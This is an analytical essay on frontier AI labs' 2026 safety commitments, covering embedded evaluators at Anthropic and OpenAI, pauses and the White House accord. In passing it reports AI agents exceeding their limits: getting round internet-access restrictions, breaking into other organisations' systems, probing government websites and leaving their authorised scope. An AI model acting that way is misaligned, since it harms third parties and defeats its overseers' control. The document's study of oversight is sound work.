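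The signatories were not yet asking for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is usually hard on the companies, supported the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and described it as one for mechanisms to use later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but would like to have the option (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

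### Sincere, or somebody else's job?

The range of signatories is the best evidence that the letter was sincere. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the industry is full of bitter rivalries, so agreement this broad is a warning people should take seriously. Mowshowitz thought the letter proved at least that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are "terrified" of what could follow. The request itself also suggests sincerity, because if governments do build a way to slow AI development, they will use it on the signatories' own employers. The 2023 sentence on extinction had no consequences for the companies whose leaders signed it.

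An Anthropic engineer who signed took little risk, because her chief executive had signed too. Employees of companies whose leaders did not sign may have taken a greater risk, so their signatures are probably more informative.

Critics object that the signatories asked Washington to act and then returned to their work. On 4 September, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves "immediately" (New York State Assembly, 2026). They said such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

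The companies can partly answer that rivals who agree to limit what they produce may break competition law. Amodei later wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. That explains why companies might not sign a joint schedule for training runs, but not why one couldn't publish, on its own, the conditions under which it would slow down if named rivals did the same.

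Companies that had recently lost sales to government intervention took some risk by inviting more. By July, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models and had kept two of Anthropic's off the market for several weeks. A cynic could also argue that the request was safe because the administration was unlikely to grant it. Trump did reject a slowdown in September, but that outcome was less obvious in July.

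In the two-firm game from the section on the 2023 letters, a worried firm will pause if it can be sure that its rival has paused too. "Pacing the Frontier" is a request for tools that would let it be sure, so a worried firm would certainly sign. But an unworried firm could sign too, since it loses nothing until somebody builds the tools, which may take years. The signatures are therefore better evidence of the employees' views than of the companies' views.

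### Amodei's pledge and Altman's reply

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that the Hugging Face breach had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

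He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show researchers a great deal about what goes wrong, and he thought even one or two more years could greatly reduce the danger. He said pacing does not mean halting training.

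Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let in embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever others did. It would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to an outside team, which would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products.

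Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing. If evaluators inside each company can see whether a training run has stopped, rivals who distrust each other have better evidence than each other's word. The pledge is therefore worth following closely even for someone who cares only about the later steps.

Altman replied on X the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he agreed about pacing, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too. Other developers offered less. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and added that research was unlikely to slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that he had not outlined any policy. Hassabis expressed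 support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. The White House accord, covered in the next section, later committed more companies to outside auditors or evaluators of some kind.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers of Amodei's essay saw a marketing ploy, while others thought pacing was nowhere near enough. The first group had noticed that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. An essay about how powerful and dangerous AI has become might well interest investors, but a company about to sell shares would not normally bring in a team of outsiders who are free to publish bad news. If Anthropic kept its pledge to do so, the pledge is better evidence of sincerity than the rest of the essay.

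### Anthropic's evaluators

Six days later, Anthropic made an odd choice for its first evaluator: Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its commercial partner. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly because of the work's "importance and urgency". Anthropic said the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds.

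The more important announcement came on 15 October, 33 days after the essay. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

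The METR team still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, meaning how Anthropic builds its models internally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worries about leaks of architectural details because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs them. METR also keeps the team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's material.

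METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

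METR is the only organisation with these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic has set up for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can criticise. Only the top tier includes employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

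The company also said a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. SecureBio lacks the last of these. Anthropic still meets its pledge, which requires only one team with employee-like access, but a headline about its several evaluators covers one strong arrangement and some weaker ones.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

After Altman made his pledge but before OpenAI fulfilled it, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, for which OpenAI had shown internal records to the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

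Balesni and Korbak both linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details, and that talking to METR was his job. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports Balesni's belief that the company dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

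On 9 October OpenAI answered that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It accused them of a breach of trust but did not say what they had done. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three had urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

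Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reasons not to describe a leak in public, and people who have lost their jobs have reasons to present themselves well. Balesni invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing to the three of them, which someone with something to hide might not do. On the other hand, he feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut off METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

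An embedded evaluator learns a great deal from what employees mention over lunch that no document contains. Employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after talking to evaluators will be more careful about what they say, whether or not those colleagues leaked anything. The three warned of this in their letter. OpenAI could have limited the damage by explaining which rule the three broke, so that other staff would know what they may still say.

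### OpenAI's evaluators

On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it called embedded assessors. Each has a different subject.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place six researchers at OpenAI for a four-month pilot and publish two reports. OpenAI will provide what they need to examine four agreed claims about whether its models work covertly against their developers. The agreement covers only specific models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information that is technically hard to supply, risky for security or valuable as intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide anything just because it looks bad.

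METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward). METR sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. A second assessment is agreed only in outline. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Goodfire, which develops methods for analysing what happens inside a model, has the least independent role. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarked that this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

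The two arrangements with the fullest published terms are METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Who pays | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Unclear |
| Systems and documents | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors can see, with three exclusions | What four agreed claims about specific models require, with exceptions |
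| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside the exclusions | With staff OpenAI has approved; contact with others goes through OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Publication | No veto | No general veto, but findings from conversations need confirmation |

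Apollo cannot publish something it learned by talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

That right could be worth a lot or very little. Suppose one finding in five would embarrass OpenAI, and that it declines to confirm 60% of those but only 10% of the harmless ones, which might involve trade secrets. When readers learn that OpenAI declined, they should put the chance that the finding was embarrassing at

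(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

If OpenAI also declined to confirm half of the harmless findings, the same calculation would give about 23%, barely above readers' starting estimate of 20%. Readers therefore learn little from a refusal by a company that refuses often, and Apollo's reports will be easier to interpret if they include a count of the refusals.

### Is this employee-like access?

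Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thought the answer for OpenAI was clearly no. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes her as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service employees use. She asked listeners to imagine being an employee with no Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She said conversations matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed.

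Mowshowitz was warmer about the agreements but also concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He welcomed them, thought nobody had forced them on OpenAI, and considered all four organisations good choices. But he noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its promises under the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September. This looked to him like a retreat from the stronger promise to the weaker one, although he hoped the pilot would lead to the stronger one.

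ITPro read the same passage as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. The passage doesn't go that far, but OpenAI was under pressure. California sued the company that same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its systems.

OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

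These are fair points about a first attempt, and the access is real, but they don't justify the phrase "employee-like", which Altman adopted when he could have promised less. Someone who is at the company for four months, sees material on four questions and asks permission before talking to most people resembles a visiting auditor. Altman gave no deadline, though, so the company can still say that fuller access is coming.

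Anthropic has done much better. Its terms for METR use the phrase in roughly its ordinary sense, since most employees of a large company can't see customer data or legal advice either. An employee working on risk might find only the exclusion of model architecture strange. Mowshowitz extends the complaint to both companies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality", since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

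### Can six people check a laboratory?

Jacob Krell, who works for the security firm Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell thought the comparison weakened the company's case, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He thought six people with as many documents to read as an employee would spend most of their time trying to keep up, and he wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the news the best he had seen all week.

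Krell is right that six people will miss most of what goes on, but they can still deter misconduct if the company doesn't know where they will look. Tax inspectors rely on the same effect. Suppose evaluators can closely examine a random tenth of a company's safety work, and the company is hiding problems in five places. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the company knows in advance which tenth they will examine, it can hide all five problems elsewhere, and the chance falls to zero.

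The scope of the access therefore matters more than the number of people. METR's team at Anthropic can follow a suspicion from one system to another, subject to the exclusions. Apollo is limited to its four claims. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR can look wherever it likes, but only within one training run.

### Who chooses the evaluators

On the day Anthropic announced the deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no evaluator should accept payment that depends on its findings.

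Accenture does not meet the second condition. It is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the people who manage a partnership worth billions will not welcome a damaging report from their own colleagues. Money is less of a concern with METR, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Even so, people who share friends and a view of the world may be too easy on one another. Readers will have to judge that from what METR publishes.

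On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, the evaluator METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that developers be open about redactions and limits on access. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more flexible. Anthropic's final terms satisfy most of METR's list. OpenAI's terms for Apollo fall short on private interviews, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches it.

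Both companies still choose their own evaluators and can presumably decline to renew them. An evaluator that wants another four months therefore has a reason to be polite in its first report. But a company that wants to look strict has a reason to keep a critical evaluator, because dismissing one publicly would be embarrassing, at least while people are paying attention. Amodei seems to accept that a voluntary arrangement is not enough. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators, among other things.

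### What it cost to stop

A company gives up some secrecy and staff time when it hosts evaluators, but it can lose much more by stopping work. Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026.

In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks where the training was aimed at deploying its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

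OpenAI went further in late September. After an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of that story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

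These were real sacrifices by a company, which makes them stronger evidence of commitment than any letter discussed so far. They also count against the claim that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. OpenAI did so in August and again in September, although its rivals had made no matching promise. It kept its position and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within a week of restarting the delayed run. A leading developer can evidently survive a short pause, but none has tried a long one.

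OpenAI's motives for the pauses are harder to judge. Each pause followed an incident or a bad test result, and a company that cared only about lawsuits and customers might have done the same. A model that ignores the limits of its task is dangerous, but it is also a poor product, because a business that uses an AI agent to update its website does not want the agent to access someone else's. A pause before anything had gone wrong would have been stronger evidence that OpenAI was concerned about safety itself.

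The September pause resembles what OpenAI's critics had stopped expecting from anyone. Development was to resume only once safeguards were ready, a condition close to the one in the policy that Anthropic had withdrawn seven months earlier. The pause may also have had a basis in OpenAI's own rules. Nolan had reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed that at the time. If the experts were right, the pauses would show a developer at least partly keeping an expensive promise.

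The public relies mostly on what OpenAI chose to announce for the dates and extent of these pauses. An evaluator with the access Altman promised could confirm that a training run had stopped, which is the use Amodei had in mind. Under the November agreements, METR could do this for the single run it is assessing, if OpenAI lets it see the relevant records, but not for later runs.

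## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary agreement about the most advanced AI models. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By signing the accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in endorsing outside checks on their work. The companies set no deadlines at first, but agreed on some in December.

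### Four layers on one page

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

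The text takes up one page, or 308 words by the count of a newsletter, AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. It describes four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
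2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure the company acts on them.

The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and manufacturers already use similar arrangements, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. The clause about hacking is more unusual. Mascellino connects it to a series of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, including four in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission.

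The team in the second layer and the auditor in the third check only whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are adequate. If a company's control is to review one in every thousand sessions in which an AI agent uses the internet, an auditor could give it a clean report for doing so, although nobody looks at the other 999. Only the word "robust" in the first layer suggests that the controls must also be adequate, and the signatories did not define it.

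Sanger (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the accord goes beyond the 2023 commitments in one respect: the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The accord's wording is weaker than that, since a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits for a week each year. Amodei and Altman had promised access like an employee's.

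### "Should" and "will"

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin judged the accord by the standard US law sets for conditions on foreign investments that might threaten national security. Those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies for the US government and was deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can impose such conditions.

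Martin first objects to the verbs in the signatories' statement that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. He says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because they are unfalsifiable. A chief executive whose company has no auditor a year later can still sincerely believe that every company should have one. If the pledge had been "we will hire an auditor by June", anyone could check in July whether the company had done so.

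Martin finds "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Their firmest promise is therefore to meet, which some of them already wanted to do. Amodei had asked the government to relax competition law so that developers could work together on safety, and Martin thinks one could read Trump's signature as a signal that federal enforcers will not object. But the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

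Martin is a little too hard on the wording, because the accord does contain a pledge. The six companies recommend the four layers to everyone and then promise to adopt them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the promise, in which the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", meaning the controls and audits, whether or not anyone requires it. The accord still does badly on Martin's test. The middle column of the table gives invented examples of terms that would pass.

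| Test | A term that would pass | The September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The company will monitor every session in which an agent can reach the internet | "Robust" controls, with no definition |
| Verifiable | A government-approved auditor will report every quarter | An auditor of the company's choice, with no duty to publish |
| Monitorable and enforceable | An agency may inspect the company and fine it | No supervising agency and no penalty |

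Martin also argues that even those leaders of AI companies who sincerely want to do more about safety will not pay for it unless extra safety work is as profitable as improving their models. He cites a Reuters report on Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. A company in that position badly needs sales, and the accord does not make neglecting safety more expensive. That is true, but incidents can be expensive by themselves, and OpenAI did not need an accord to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week because of its behaviour in tests.

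### The critics

Nautilus collected several early reactions, most of them mocking. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of generative AI, summarised the accord as "We agree not to be regulated", followed by an agreement to give the public no voice and a request for trust. This is a guess about motives, and the signatories did write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Marcus's better point is that the accord does not mention pacing AI development, which Amodei, Musk and Brockman's colleague Altman had all endorsed earlier that month, and which they or their companies left out of the document they signed. Trump had just rejected a slowdown, so he would probably not have signed anything that called for one, but the six companies could have published a statement without him.

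Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, found the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for breaking it. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, objected that the signatories left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposed no way to measure them.

The missing definitions matter for the kind of incident that led to the accord. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to finish a task, and the agent breaks into someone else's server to do it. The agent is aligned if alignment means pursuing the user's goal, but badly misaligned if it means staying within the limits the user would want. If a company may choose the definition after the incident, it could almost always pick one that its agent met.

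Jeff Ladish, an AI safety advocate, wrote that "Self-regulation isn't working," citing the series of incidents as evidence. Sanger makes the same case at more length, noting that the companies had already built layers of early warning systems, that by the companies' own account these failed, and that they discovered nearly all the incidents afterwards. AI Central argues that the accord asks for nothing new because every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. That argument fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than xAI, which had released Grok 4 without a safety report.

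The incidents show that the companies' existing controls were inadequate. They are weaker evidence that outside auditing doesn't work, because few outsiders had enough access to catch anything before that autumn.

### What supporters expect from it

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but citizens can go to court over a constitution, and they cannot do so over the accord. He came closer to giving a reason to trust it when he told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other". The six companies are fierce rivals and have a strong motive to expose one another's failures, but they cannot see one another's training runs, and the accord gives them no right to inspect them.

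Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. He wrote on X that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to controls and several layers of review, and that this should give people more confidence in the technology. A common minimum is useful, as he suggests, but as with a joint pause, each company needs to be able to check that its rivals are complying, so the quality of the audits matters to the companies as well as to the public. Companies outside the accord could also undercut the six that joined by adopting weaker standards.

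The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a fuller defence in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It likes that companies choose their own auditors, without government licensing, because the rules can then change as quickly as the technology. It also argues that auditors may find a flaw before it does damage and that, if something goes wrong anyway, their reports could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

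The last of these benefits does not depend on goodwill, because a manager who ignored an auditor's written warning would struggle to defend that decision to a jury. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who put little in writing.

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who used to lead Google's policy work on responsible AI, thinks companies have good reasons to comply. In an interview in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he said that people are sceptical of AI and will use it more if they trust the companies that make it. He added that many people in those companies are genuinely worried. He also described how federal regulators could act on broken promises, which the next section covers.

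Some politicians want to build on the third layer. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). David Sacks answers that existing laws punish negligent companies. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback if the damage could be as large as Amodei fears.

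### The deadlines set in December

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House published a statement on X afterwards. The table uses the statement's verbs as CNA (2026) reported them.

| Deadline | What the companies will do | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" |
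| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

Three of the four commitments are firm, and the last is an aim. This is odd, because a company can set its own board's schedule much more easily than it can write good technical standards. Some companies may need to find suitable directors first, though.

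These dates fix part of what Martin criticised. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted. The deadline is a better test of the other four companies than of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already announced agreements with outside evaluators by mid-November.

The sequence is less reassuring because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. According to *EUA* (2026), from the Brazilian news site TNOnline, the companies also stressed the importance of developing standards for the audits, which suggests that satisfactory ones do not yet exist. They will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose members scored highest in the study of the 2023 commitments. But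 since the White House called the standards "internal", each company may still be able to write its own.

Neither CNA nor TNOnline mentions a penalty for missing a deadline. Crowell & Moring notes that a federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its report is therefore due on about 1 February, the day after the companies' last deadline, which will give the government a natural occasion to comment on whether they met their deadlines.

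### The precedent of Responsible Care

The chemical industry has policed itself for long enough that researchers could measure the results. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, but the disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. A few years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's US trade association, launched Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of practice in areas such as pollution prevention, plant safety and emergency planning. Members reported their own progress, and at first the programme did not require outside audits.

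Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories report releasing. Large plants release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make, so King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release and scored each company on whether its plants did better or worse than that. They then compared the association's members with non-member chemical companies.

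The members did not improve faster than the non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. The comparison is essential because, if members had cut their releases from 100 to 70 while non-members cut theirs from 100 to 65 (invented figures), the association could have published its members' figures alone as proof of success.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that participation made industrial accidents less likely.

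The two findings are compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while a slow chemical release mostly harms the neighbours. If that explains the difference, the accord may work best against incidents that embarrass the company, such as an agent breaking into another firm's servers. It would do less about a model that makes fraud slightly easier for thousands of people, because that harm is hard to trace to the developer.

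### Do outside auditors make a difference?

These studies cover a period before Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in the 2000s, so they show what happened when companies checked themselves. The AI companies, by contrast, have promised an auditor from the start. Evidence from other environmental schemes suggests that auditors can help, depending on how they get their work.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005). An outside auditor certifies that a facility has the required management systems, but the facility does not have to publish the audit or reach any particular level of emissions. This is close to the third layer of the accord. Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities in the United States reduced their pollution more than others did, even after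 they tried to account for cleaner facilities possibly being more willing to join. Research on the standard in other settings has had mixed results.

How auditors are chosen and paid can greatly affect whether they report truthfully, as Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues showed in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to have their pollution audited, and they normally chose and paid the auditor themselves. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the normal system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. Those in the experimental group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and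 their factories reduced their pollution.

The six AI companies have agreed to "hire" their auditors, which resembles the system in Gujarat before the reform. The accord also allows a better arrangement, in which the companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Anthropic has said it would eventually like the money to be pooled this way.

Responsible Care had more than a hundred members, so a careless company could hope that nobody would notice it. The accord has only six signatories, all famous, so each has more to lose from a scandal and can watch the others more closely. But the accord's effects are harder to test. King and Lenox could test the chemical companies' claims because Congress had responded to Bhopal by making factories disclose their releases. Nobody has comparable yearly figures on how often each AI company's models go beyond their limits.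 A researcher would also struggle to find a comparison group, because most of the leading American developers signed the accord.

### Does a voluntary accord keep laws away?

Critics often object that voluntary agreements replace laws that a government would otherwise have passed. Some of the accord's supporters see this as a benefit. Cato hopes the accord will quell some of the "concerns fueling calls for further AI regulation".

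The public may still gain from the exchange if the voluntary agreement works well enough. Suppose that a good law had a 40% chance of passing, and that the accord reduces the chance to 10%. The public's chance of getting the law's full benefit falls by 30 percentage points, and it has a 90% chance of getting only the accord. It breaks even if the accord achieves one third (0.3/0.9) of what the law would have achieved. If companies mostly ignore the accord, the public would be worse off than with no accord.

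*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains why a company might act on an accord like this one. Campaigning for a law takes effort, so companies can prevent a campaign by behaving just well enough that people decide it isn't worth the trouble. Using data from US states, the economists found that a greater threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, led companies to release less of certain toxic chemicals. On this account, self-regulation works because of the threat of a law, so companies will have less reason to keep to the accord if it convinces voters that the problem is under control.

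Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough, so it followed them with the executive order that Trump later revoked. Sanger adds that pharmaceutical companies are not allowed to approve their own drugs, nor is Boeing allowed to certify its own planes.

AI Central has almost the opposite worry, that the accord will become law and create the barrier to smaller firms that critics of the 2023 letters feared. The signatories already have most of the staff and committees that the four layers require. Both objections could be right if the accord first delays legislation and then serves as its template. The National Law Review is more hopeful about the accord as a template, since legislators could keep the four layers and add what the signatories left out, such as standards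 for the auditors' independence and rules about what they must report.

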